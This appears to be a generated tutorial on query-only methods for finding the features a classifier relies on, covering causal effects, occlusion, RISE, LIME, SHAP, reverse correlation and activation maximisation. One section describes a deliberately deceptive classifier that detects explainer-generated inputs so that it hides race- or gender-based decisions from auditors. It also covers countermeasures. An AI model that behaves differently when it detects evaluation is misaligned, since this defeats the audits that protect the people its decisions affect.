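# How to find out which features a classifier uses for each class without looking inside it

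## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "boat", "car" and "dog". Developers show a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels. Because nobody writes out the rules the classifier follows, it can be very accurate while its developers cannot say which properties of a picture raise or lower the score for "boat". Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, recall a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Such a network does well when only the wolves are in snow, but it mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf. Worry about this kind of error led physicians to audit classifiers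 that diagnose skin cancer.

A feature is a property of the input that a person could name, such as a colour, an object, a texture or a background. Many papers say "attribute" or "concept" instead. One way to find the features behind a score is to study the network's layers. Another is to send the network well-chosen pictures and watch how the scores change. A method is called query-only if it needs only the classifier's outputs for inputs the user chooses.

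### Scores, log-odds and a boat classifier

Write x for the input and S_c(x) for the score of class c. Most classifiers scale their scores so that each lies between 0 and 1 and all of them sum to 1, and users then read them as probabilities. For arithmetic it often helps to convert a score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.881 has log-odds of 2, and a score of 0.119 has log-odds of −2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the contributions of several features can add up.

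An invented classifier makes this concrete. It answers one question, whether a picture shows a boat, and it follows this rule:

log-odds of "boat" = −2 + 1 × hull + 3 × water

Here "hull" is 1 if the picture shows a hull and 0 if it does not, and "water" is defined the same way, so four kinds of picture are possible.

| Picture | Log-odds | Score for "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| No hull, no water | −2 | 0.119 |
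| Hull, no water | −1 | 0.269 |
| Water, no hull | 1 | 0.731 |
| Hull and water | 2 | 0.881 |

The classifier gives a boat on a trailer a "boat" score of 0.269 and an empty lake a score of 0.731. Water is a spurious feature of this classifier because it raises the score for "boat" but isn't part of what "boat" means. Many of the pictures, usually the ones with water, also show sky, but the rule doesn't use sky. Real classifiers don't come with a rule we can read, so we have to find their features through experiments.

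### Common, predictive, used

People who say that a feature "matters" for a class may mean any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the feature is common in pictures of the class. Sky is common in pictures of boats, but also in pictures of kites and churches, so it may not help much in telling these classes apart. A stronger claim is that the feature helps predict the class. For example, boats appear in a larger share of pictures with water than of pictures without it. Both claims describe a collection of pictures, so anyone can check them by counting, without a classifier. The claim that a classifier uses the feature is about the classifier itself, so checking it requires running the classifier.

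In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared how strongly features predict a label with whether text classifiers use them. Their main test used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They looked for surface patterns associated with one of the labels and measured each association with an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The word "never", for instance, has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. Ten patterns passed their statistical checks. They then used a language model to rewrite sentences without each pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and recorded how the classifier's score changed. BERT, a widely used text network, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the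 same pairs, relied on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of about 10, but neither network used it.

They found a sharper gap in film reviews. BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns that strongly predicted a favourable or unfavourable verdict and occurred often enough to test. The rewriting is meant to preserve the review's verdict, so other approving or disapproving words can still signal it. The result therefore applies to those particular words, and BERT may well rely on approving language in general. Whether a classifier appears to rely on a feature can depend on how narrowly the feature is defined.

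### Reliance as an average effect

A classifier relies on a feature for a class if changing only that feature changes the class's score. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put a number on this by averaging. For a feature F and a class c:

reliance = average over pictures of ( S_c(picture with F) − S_c(same picture without F) )

A positive value means that F raises the score, a negative value that F lowers it. Goyal and colleagues write the same quantity in the notation of causal inference:

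E( f(I) | do(C = 1) ) − E( f(I) | do(C = 0) )

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, C is the feature, and E is an average. The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the feature. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to have the feature with other images that happen to lack it.

For the boat classifier, adding water raises the score from 0.119 to 0.731 in a picture without a hull, and from 0.269 to 0.881 in a picture with one. The effect of water is 0.612 in both cases. The effect of a hull is 0.150, with or without water, and the effect of sky is 0. The effects match across pictures only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the constant in the rule were −6 instead of −2, water would still add 3 to the log-odds, but in a picture without a hull it would raise the score only from 0.002 to 0.047. An effect measured on scores depends on the starting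 score, so a report of an effect should state the scale.

Sky has no effect on the "boat" score, but pictures with sky still score higher on average. Suppose that half of all pictures contain water, that sky appears in 90% of the pictures with water and 10% of those without, and that half of all pictures show a hull, independently of the other features. The average "boat" score is then 0.745 for pictures with sky and 0.255 for pictures without it. This gap of 0.490 arises entirely because sky tends to appear with water. The gap for hulls is only 0.150, so ranking features by these gaps would put sky, which the classifier ignores, far above hulls, which it uses.

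Goyal and colleagues produced this error on purpose. They drew images of a single bar, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and made 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars red. They measured the true effect of colour by redrawing images with only the colour changed, and it was 0.00. The plain comparison of red with green images gave 0.21, close to the gap of 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) that a perfect classifier using only orientation would show. TCAV, a measure computed from a network's internal representations, gave colour 0.76. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the true effect rose to 0.58, and both correlational measures gave 1.00. A strong correlation in the training data can therefore make a classifier rely on a feature, but the size of the correlation is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on it.

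The definition requires changing "only that feature", which is harder than it looks. Goyal and colleagues note that when features exclude each other, one cannot be set while the others stay fixed. Other features bring further changes with them. In an example from *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), adding makeup has a larger effect on a classifier of facial attractiveness if the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows may change too than if only the makeup changes. Both numbers are legitimate answers to different questions, but reliance, as defined here, is the effect of makeup alone.

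### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation concerns one input. The best-known kind is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected the score. A class-level explanation concerns all inputs of a class. Goyal and colleagues call this kind "global", while *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls it "semi-local" and keeps "global" for explanations of the entire model.

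A feature's local effect is the difference it makes to the score for a single input, and reliance is the average of these differences. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women, using faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one photograph a score of 0.88 for "woman", and after a generated edit removed the glasses the score was 0.40, a local effect of 0.48. With a classifier trained on more balanced data, a similar edit to another photograph moved the score only from 0.94 to 0.92.

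A feature can have a large effect on the score in one image without having that effect in general. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier had been 55% confident of "bee" and became 97% confident of "fly". This shows that the pasted object can change the score in that photograph. Testing whether traffic lights raise the "fly" score in general requires averaging the change in score over many photographs. But a feature that raises the score in half the photographs and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero, so the spread of the individual changes is also worth checking.

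### Levels of access

What an investigator can learn depends on what the classifier's owner lets them see.

| Access | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Label only | The name of the winning class, sometimes a ranked list of names |
| Scores | A number for every class, or for the top few |
| Gradient access | How each class score changes with each input value |
| Internals | The network's weights, and the activations (intermediate values) of its layers |

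Reliance on a feature is much harder to detect without the scores. If the boat classifier returned only "boat" or "not boat", with the line at 0.5, adding water would always flip the answer and adding a hull never would, so you could not tell from these pictures that it relies on hulls. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared access to scores with access to labels alone on a different task, altering a photograph slightly until a classifier assigned it a wrong class chosen in advance. This took a median of 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. One commercial service they cite charged at least 2.40 dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, the attack would have cost about 28 dollars with scores and about 6,500 dollars without them.

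The line between scores and gradients is softer, because a user with scores can estimate a gradient. Ilyas and colleagues add a faint pattern of random noise u to the picture, subtract the same pattern from the original, and compare the two scores. With n such patterns at strength σ, the estimate is:

gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × sum over the patterns of ( S_c(x + σu) − S_c(x − σu) ) × u

The gradient estimate shifts toward patterns that raise the score. Attackers still use estimators of this kind, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes. These estimators need many queries for each picture. A gradient, whether estimated or exact, also differs from reliance because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) includes a case in which the gradient misleads. When a score is already close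 to 1, a tiny change barely affects it, even if removing a whole feature would lower it.

### What "black-box" and "model-agnostic" hide

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses "black-box" in the strict sense, for methods that interact with a model only through its interface. Such a method is also model-agnostic, because it works unchanged whatever is behind the interface. *LeapFactual* (2025) even includes explanations of judgements made by human annotators, for whom there are no gradients.

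Much of the literature uses "black box" and "model-agnostic" more loosely. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) calls its method model-agnostic and in the same sentence requires the classifier's gradient. The method in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) needs both gradients and second derivatives. Here "black box" means a model that people find opaque, whatever access the method needs. Wan and colleagues call a family of methods model-agnostic even though it includes Grad-CAM, which reads a layer inside the network.

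Researchers disagree about what counts as black-box access. Ilyas and colleagues include access to the scores of all classes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI systems in general, classes access to output probabilities as "grey-box", between black-box and full "white-box" access. It is therefore safest to check which inputs a method requires instead of relying on the label. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) lists these inputs for methods that make counterfactual images, which are edited versions of real images to which the classifier gives a different answer. The four earlier methods in its comparison all need gradients, while its own method needs only images and the classifier's predictions. For class-level explanations, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues,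 2026) reports that earlier methods needed gradients, internals or a set of suitable images, although many commercial classifiers return only probabilities.

### Generators: GANs and diffusion models

Changing one feature of a photograph requires redrawing part of it convincingly. Most methods do this with a generator, a model that produces or edits realistic images, and two designs are the most common.

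A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The first turns a list of random numbers into an image. The second learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the first learns to produce images that the second classifies as real. After training, small changes to the numbers change the image gradually.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and having the model predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a plausible picture remains. In many diffusion models, a written description, such as "a boat on a trailer", guides each step. To edit a real photograph, a user can add some noise to it and have the model remove that noise using a different description.

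Both kinds of generator learn from collections of pictures and can learn the correlations in them. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator asked for bicycles may also add cars. A collateral change is one that an edit makes by accident, and it can undo the advantage of intervening. Suppose a generator adds sky to pictures without water and also adds water to one in four of them. The boat classifier's score would rise by 0.612 in those pictures and stay the same in the rest. The measured effect of sky would be 0.153, slightly more than the true effect of a hull.

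## Adding noise and hiding parts of the input

An investigator who doesn't yet know which features to test can alter the input at random and look for a pattern in the classifier's answers. Psychologists developed this method, called reverse correlation, to find out what people look or listen for. According to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, it began with a question about hearing, although vision researchers have used it most. The method needs only the winning class, so it works even when the classifier's scores are unavailable.

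### Averaging noise by answer

The experimenter generates many images in which every pixel is random and asks the observer whether each one shows A or B. Subtracting the average of the images labelled B from the average of those labelled A gives a classification image. It is bright where bright pixels made the answer A more likely, dark where they made B more likely, and close to zero where the pixels made no difference.

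Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, tried this on people. They generated 150,000 noise images by drawing random values for visual features such as edges and converting them into pictures, since raw pixel noise almost never resembles an object. They then paid online workers ten cents per 100 images to mark the ones that looked like cars. None of the images contained a car, yet the average of the marked images showed a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. When the target was a sports ball, the average was red for workers in India and orange or brown for workers in the United States, perhaps because the first group pictured cricket balls and the second pictured basketballs.

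Experimenters often add the noise to a real picture of A or B instead of showing it alone. Write n̄(s, r) for the average noise in trials where the picture showed s and the observer answered r. The classification image is then:

c = ( n̄(A, A) + n̄(B, A) ) − ( n̄(A, B) + n̄(B, B) )

*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* notes that, with human observers, a blurred base picture cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. The average can then show only variations on the base picture, which also narrows the search.

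### What the average recovers

Suppose that a classifier gives each of d pixels a weight, multiplies each pixel of the noise image n by its weight, and answers A if the total w · n is positive. Any noise image splits into a part that lies along w and a remainder at right angles to it. Only the part along w affects the answer, so the remainder averages out to zero. If the pixels are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, a long experiment on noise alone gives:

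c = 2σ √(2/π) × w/|w| ≈ 1.6σ × w/|w|

For two pixels with weights 3 and 4, and σ = 1, the classification image is (0.96, 1.28). Its values have the same ratio as the weights, but they don't show how large the weights are overall.

The same arithmetic gives the number of trials needed. After N trials, each pixel of c has a random error of about 2σ/√N. If all the weights are equal in size, the pixel values of c are three times as large as this error after about 14 trials per input value. That is roughly 11,000 trials for a 28 × 28 pixel grey picture and 2.1 million for a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture.

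The type of noise matters too. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, warn that reverse correlation gives rigorous results only for Gaussian inputs. For a system that responds to a single direction, Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, require only that all noise images of the same overall strength be equally likely. Both works concern nerve cells, but their mathematics also applies to any system with a yes-or-no output. Photographs meet neither condition, so averaging the photographs that a classifier calls "boat" doesn't recover its weights.

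The method can fail completely with strongly nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier answers "bar" whenever a stripe is either much lighter or much darker than its surroundings. It gives the same answer to a noise image and its negative, so the two cancel in the average and the classification image is blank. Samengo and Gollisch describe this problem for a standard model of cells in the visual cortex. They study a remedy that measures how much the accepted noise varies in each direction, instead of its average. For a 28 × 28 pixel picture, this means estimating 307,720 variances and covariances instead of 784 averages.

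A smaller departure from linearity distorts the image without erasing it, as *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* points out, and the distortion can be hard to notice. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) had people look for a faint striped patch in four kinds of noise. Within each kind, their answers passed tests for a weighted sum. But no single set of weights explained all four kinds, so Neri had to add a mechanism that adjusts the strength of the response. Passing a linearity test with one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of linearity with another kind, and weaker still with photographs.

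### Noise experiments on trained classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, showed one million noise images to a small network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits. They then averaged the images that the network classified as each digit. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy for a person to recognise, and they began to look like digits after 10,000 images. The network classified most of the noise images as 8. For networks that distinguished only two digits, Borji and Lin used about 10 million trials.

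To measure how much these templates capture, they assigned each test digit to the template it matched best.

| Templates | Correct on digits |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10% |
| Noise averages from the network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from a linear classifier | 47.6% |
| Average of real digits in each class | 63.1% |
| Actual weights of the linear classifier | 83.8% |

The linear classifier's noise averages identified digits better than the network's, even though only the network's looked like digits. A recognisable template therefore does not prove that the method has captured what the classifier does.

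On small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages scored 23.7% but didn't resemble the objects. Borji and Lin suggest that these objects are less well aligned than digits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one million images of structured noise were far too few. The templates from the best of seven networks were right 0.18% of the time, against 0.1% for chance, and that network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. Another network put all the noise into six classes. Empty classes are an easy warning sign, because they have no images to average. Borji and Lin had also shrunk the noise to 32 × 32 pixels, although the networks had learned from larger pictures.

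Using noise that already has some structure reduces the number of trials needed. Borji and Lin briefly trained a generator on digits, and about 100 of its vague, digit-like images were enough to compute the templates. But a template built from such images partly reflects the generator's training images.

The method works best for narrow questions. Borji and Lin drew a small cross in the top-left corner of half of the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network's noise averages were strong in exactly that corner. Averaging pixel by pixel works when a feature is always in the same place, as the crosses were.

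Sound recordings converted to a fixed grid of measurements have the same advantage. Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, recorded 22 women reading aloud before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep. They trained classifiers to tell the recordings apart, added random noise to the inputs over thousands of trials, and made a map by averaging the noisy inputs that the classifier still got right. As a check, they trained 50 classifiers for each woman on different parts of her recordings. The maps from these classifiers had an average correlation of 0.91. The average was 0.20 for classifiers trained on all the women together, and the researchers chose not to interpret those maps. Repeating the analysis on retrained classifiers is a simple safeguard, although it requires access to the training data.

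### Hiding one patch at a time

*Classification images*, a review of the method in vision research, includes a variant in which the noise multiplies the picture instead of being added to it. Where the multiplier is zero, that part of the picture is hidden. Hiding parts of a real photograph keeps the rest of it natural, so the investigator no longer has to wait for random noise to resemble a boat.

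The simplest version slides an opaque square across the picture. Let m be a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and let f be the filling, usually plain grey. For each position i of the square, the hidden picture and the effect are:

x_i = x × (1 − m_i) + f × m_i

effect(i) = S_c(x) − S_c(x_i)

A positive effect means that the score fell when the square covered that position. Plotting the effects at their positions gives a saliency map. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a 29 × 29 pixel square in steps of 3 pixels across 224 × 224 pixel pictures. This gives 66 × 66 positions, or 4,356 queries, plus one for the original. The size of the square is arbitrary and can change the map radically. A small square may cover too little of an object to affect the score, while a large one blurs the boundary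 between an object and its surroundings.

### Random masks, linear fits and Shapley values

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many places at once. It draws N random masks in which each pixel is visible with probability p, and scores the picture under each mask. Write z_k(i) = 1 if mask k leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it. The map is:

map(i) = 1/(N p) × sum over masks of S_c(x under mask k) × z_k(i)

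This estimates the average score when pixel i is visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who introduced RISE in 2018, drew smooth masks from a coarse grid and used 4,000 to 8,000 of them per picture. An irrelevant pixel gets the average score over all masks rather than zero, so the map needs to be compared with that average.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) first divides the picture into R regions of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random sets of regions and fits a linear formula to the scores. With z_kj = 1 if region j is visible in sample k, LIME chooses the numbers b that minimise:

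sum over samples of π_k × ( S_c(x_k) − b_0 − b_1 z_k1 − … − b_R z_kR )² + penalty

The coefficient b_j is the estimated contribution of region j. The weight π_k is larger for samples closer to the original picture, and the penalty pushes small coefficients to zero. Agarwal and Nguyen used the usual settings of 50 regions and 1,000 samples. The fit assumes that the regions' contributions are additive, at least near this picture.

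Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine revealing the M features of a picture one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature j is the average rise in the score at the moment j appears. If v(T) is the score with only the features in set T visible, this is:

φ_j = sum over sets T without j of [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × ( v(T with j) − v(T) )

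For example, the invented boat classifier can score a picture with a hull, water and sky. The hull adds 0.150 to the score with or without water, so its Shapley value is 0.150. Calculated the same way, the value for water is 0.612 and the value for sky is 0. The three values add up to 0.762, which is the difference between the scores of the full and the empty picture, as is always the case with Shapley values.

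The exact calculation needs 2^M queries, which is about a thousand million million for 50 regions. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling sets and fitting a linear formula as LIME does, but with the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |T|) × |T| × (M − |T|) ]

where C(M, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must also match the scores of the full and the empty picture. With every set included, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. The standard software samples 2M + 2,048 sets by default.

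At the price of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries quoted earlier for a commercial service, the settings above would cost:

| Method | Queries per picture | Cost per picture | Cost for 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 4,357 | $10.46 | $1,046 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | $9.60 to $19.20 | $960 to $1,920 |
| LIME, 50 regions | 1,000 | $2.40 | $240 |
| KernelSHAP, 50 regions | 2,148 | $5.16 | $516 |

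*What You See is What You Classify* avoids most of this repeated computation by training a second network to predict a separate mask for each class in one pass. Training it normally involves passing gradients through the classifier, so the method doesn't suit a service that returns only scores.

### When either feature is enough

Hiding one thing at a time can miss features that the classifier uses. For example, a different version of the boat classifier might give "boat" a score of 0.9 if the picture shows a hull, water or both, and 0.1 otherwise. In a picture with both, hiding only one leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still visible, so sliding a square that covers one at a time reveals neither feature.

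Methods that hide several regions at once find both features. The table shows their results for a picture with a hull, water and sky. Every combination of visible regions is equally likely, and LIME uses equal weights and no penalty.

| Method | Original rule: hull, water, sky | Either suffices: hull, water, sky |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region | 0.150, 0.612, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| RISE | 0.575, 0.806, 0.500 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 |
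| LIME | 0.150, 0.612, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.150, 0.612, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

The 0.4 divides the credit fairly, but it is not the effect of any actual change to the full picture. LIME's formula for the "either suffices" classifier also predicts a score of 1.1 for the full picture, which is impossible, and 0.3 for the empty one. A poor fit between predicted and actual scores indicates that contributions don't add up. LIME's usual weights, which are larger for pictures with little hidden, lower both coefficients towards 0, the sliding square's answer.

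Hiding regions in pairs reveals this kind of backup. With 50 regions there are 1,225 pairs, and testing them all takes about as many queries as an ordinary LIME run, but there are 19,600 groups of three. An investigator who suspects particular features can avoid most of these queries by hiding all of the water, then all of the hull, and then both.

### What to put in the hole

Covering part of an image with a grey square removes information and also adds the square itself, which the classifier may never have seen in training. Agarwal and Nguyen give the example of a freight car that a classifier recognised with a score of 0.832. Covering part of the car lowered the score to 0.391. Greying out regions of the background, with the car still present, lowered it to 0.003.

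They also ran LIME on 200 pictures with 500 samples each. In about a fifth of the greyed samples, the winning class was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), whatever the picture showed. When almost every sample scores near zero for the class of interest, LIME has little to fit, and its map changes with the random seed. It is therefore useful to check which classes win on the greyed samples before trusting a map.

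Blur has the opposite weakness of removing too little information. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled each hole in four ways, and counted how often a classifier still identified the bird correctly.

| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

When the whole picture was blurred, the correct class still had an average score of 0.32 over 2,000 pictures. Noise gave the lowest average, but it isn't necessarily the best filling, because it may lower the score by confusing the classifier. Even a perfect filling shouldn't bring the average to zero, because the background can be a real clue to the species.

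Hidden parts look most natural when a generative model fills them with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen found that covering a large square entirely outside the object changed the score by 0.09 on average when the square was grey, and by 0.04 when its content was generated. Generated fillings also made LIME's maps more stable across random seeds. The gain was smaller when they used the maps to locate objects. LIME's error fell from 28.1% to 26.6%, and the sliding square's from 41.9% to 39.0%, while drawing a box around the whole picture gave 39.7%. Locating the object is also a questionable test, because if a classifier recognises boats by the water, an accurate map should highlight the water and not the boat.

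Their other main test removes the most important pixels first and measures how fast the score falls. Generated fillings also did better on this test, but the test itself blanks out pixels, so it has the same problem it is meant to evaluate.

The result depends on what the generator has to paint. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) describes FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues that gives each pixel its own probability of being dropped. The algorithm samples a mask from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, feeds the picture to the classifier, and updates the probabilities. Agarwal and Nguyen tested a version that looks for the smallest part of the picture that preserves the answer. The generator then has to paint a whole background around the remaining object, and it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. Another version looks for the smallest part whose removal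 destroys the answer. This lowered the location error from 27.9% to 24.0%, because the generator has the easier job of painting background where the object was. Both versions use the classifier's gradient to adjust their masks, so neither works through queries alone.

A realistic filling can also put the feature back. Suppose someone hides the water under a boat, and the generator fills in water again four times out of five because the hull and horizon are still visible. The original boat classifier's score then falls by 0.122 on average instead of 0.612. The smaller drop correctly measures how much the score depends on that region, given what the rest of the picture implies, but it badly underestimates how much the classifier relies on water. Comparing two fillings and looking at a few dozen of the filled pictures usually reveals the problem.

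### Tables of data

In a table of records, such as loan applications, the features are already named, so there is no need to search for regions. Removing a value still requires a replacement. SHAP software commonly takes replacements from other records and averages the scores, which changes what the Shapley values mean. For example, suppose the original boat classifier scores a picture of a boat on a trailer, and the replacements come from pictures in which hulls and water each appear half the time, independently. The average score is 0.5. Relative to that average, the hull contributes 0.075 and the absent water contributes −0.306, which brings the score to 0.269. If "hidden" instead means "absent", the hull contributes 0.150 and the water contributes 0.

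Permutation importance shuffles one column of the table among the records and leaves the others alone:

importance(F) = accuracy on the real table − average accuracy after shuffling F

One shuffle of 1,000 records takes 1,000 queries per feature, and most people repeat it several times. The measure also needs the correct labels, because it records how much a feature helps the classifier to be right, which can differ from how much the classifier relies on it. Suppose boats are the pictures with hulls, and water is independent of hulls. The boat classifier is then right half the time both before and after the water column is shuffled, so water has an importance of 0, although it has by far the largest effect on the score. The average size of the change in score, which can be measured without labels, is 0.306 for water, 0.075 for hulls and 0 for sky.

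Partial dependence sets the feature to a chosen value v in every record and averages the scores:

PD_F(v) = average over records of S_c(record with F set to v)

For the boat classifier, this is 0.806 with water and 0.194 without it. The difference, 0.612, equals the reliance defined earlier. For a numerical feature such as income, the result is a curve, and computing 20 points on it with 1,000 records takes 20,000 queries. Opposite effects in different records can cancel and make the curve flat, so it helps to draw the curves of individual records as well.

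Both methods create records that could not exist, such as a four-year-old with a driving licence. The classifier's predictions for these records may be arbitrary, as with grey squares. Shuffling only among similar records reduces the problem, but the classifier can then rely on a related column instead of the shuffled one, which lowers the shuffled column's measured importance.

### Classifiers that recognise the test

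Unrealistic inputs also give a dishonest owner an opening. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier with two rules inside and a detector that chooses between them:

answer = biased rule, if the input looks like a real record; harmless rule, otherwise

They trained the detector on real records and on the altered records that LIME or SHAP generates. The data were tables on criminal reoffending, crime rates and credit, and the biased rule used only race or gender. The classifier applied the biased rule to real people's records and the harmless rule to most of the altered ones, so LIME and SHAP ranked irrelevant features at the top. The deception worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

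Later work tries to counter the detector. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) describes how to generate altered records that resemble real ones more closely, so the detector finds fewer of them. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes looking for classifiers that behave differently on altered and real inputs, and discarding altered samples that stand out. Neither approach is guaranteed to work against an owner who knows how the auditor samples. An auditor can also change only the recorded race in real applications, which keeps each record close to the original and tests the suspected rule directly. The attack needs someone who intends to deceive, but honest classifiers can also behave differently on strange inputs than on ordinary ones.

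### From many maps to a class

Averaging the maps of many inputs can show which features a classifier uses for a class when each position always means the same thing, as in centred digits or voice measurements. In photographs of ships, the hull may be on the left in one and on the right in the next, so the average is a smudge in the middle.

The better course is to average by kind of region. Have a person or a segmentation program (one that outlines objects) mark the hull, water and sky in each picture. Then hide each kind of region completely and compute:

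class effect of region g = average over pictures with g of ( S_c(picture) − S_c(picture with g hidden) )

With 100 pictures and three kinds of region, this takes 400 queries and would cost about one dollar. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 100 pictures has a standard error of 0.03. The sample should include pictures of other classes, since water may also raise the "boat" score of an empty lake. The detailed maps are worth paying for mainly at the start, when nobody knows which regions to mark.

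Opposite effects can cancel in such an average. Thoret and colleagues had 22 sets of maps, and instead of averaging them, which would have blurred their differences, they looked for the main ways in which the maps differed. The largest difference, in speech rhythm, accounted for 36% of the variation. For some women the classifier associated a flattened voice with lost sleep, and for others an unusually animated one. A second pattern, in the tone quality of vowels, accounted for 24%.

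Even a result that is stable across a whole class shows only where a feature is. If hiding the water lowers the "boat" score, the cause might be the blue colour, the texture of the ripples, a reflection or the straight line of the horizon, because the square hides them all at once. "The classifier uses water" is therefore a person's interpretation of the map, and testing it requires changing the colour while keeping the ripples, or the reverse. Some features, such as a photograph's overall brightness or the colour cast of a particular camera, have no specific location for the map to show.

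## Generating inputs that a class responds to most

Hiding parts of a photograph tests only the features that the photograph contains. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that most methods of explaining classifiers have a similar limit, because they need a dataset and describe only how the classifier handles the features in it. The alternative is to build an input from scratch and keep changing it to raise the score for one class. Any feature that appears in the finished picture may be one the classifier uses for that class.

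For the invented boat classifier, the search would end with a picture of a hull and water, which scores 0.881. Someone looking at it could suspect that the classifier uses the water, but couldn't tell that water counts three times as much as the hull. The picture might also contain sky, which has no effect on the score, so each candidate feature still needs its own test.

### The objective and its penalty

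Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, look for the image x that maximises:

z_c(x) − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values of x)

Here z_c is the raw score for class c, before the network scales the scores to add up to 1. A pixel value of zero stands for the average of the training pictures, so the penalty discourages extreme colours, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search starts from the average picture and follows the gradient.

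The usual scaling, called softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(z_c) / sum over all classes k of exp(z_k)

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score z_c because the probability P_c can rise without any change in z_c. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "boat", 1 for "car" and 0 for "dog", which gives "boat" a probability of 0.665. Lowering the other two scores by 4 raises that probability to 0.991, although nothing in the picture has become more like a boat. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising P_c and got less clear pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same result and adds another possible reason, which is that P_c is harder to maximise.

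People who can only query a classifier often see only its probabilities. They can't recover the raw scores from these, because adding the same number to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But they can calculate the difference between two classes' raw scores, since z_boat − z_car equals ln P_boat − ln P_car.

An unrestricted search usually produces noise that scores very highly. Researchers have tried many restrictions, and each one affects what the resulting image can show.

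| Restriction | What it lets through | What it hides or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any pattern that raises the score | Recognisable features, buried in noise |
| Small pixel values | Faint patterns spread over the picture | Strong contrasts |
| Smoothness, by blurring or by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels | Broad shapes and colours | Edges and fine textures |
| Random shifts, turns and changes of size at each step | Patterns that work in many positions | Features tied to one position, size or orientation |
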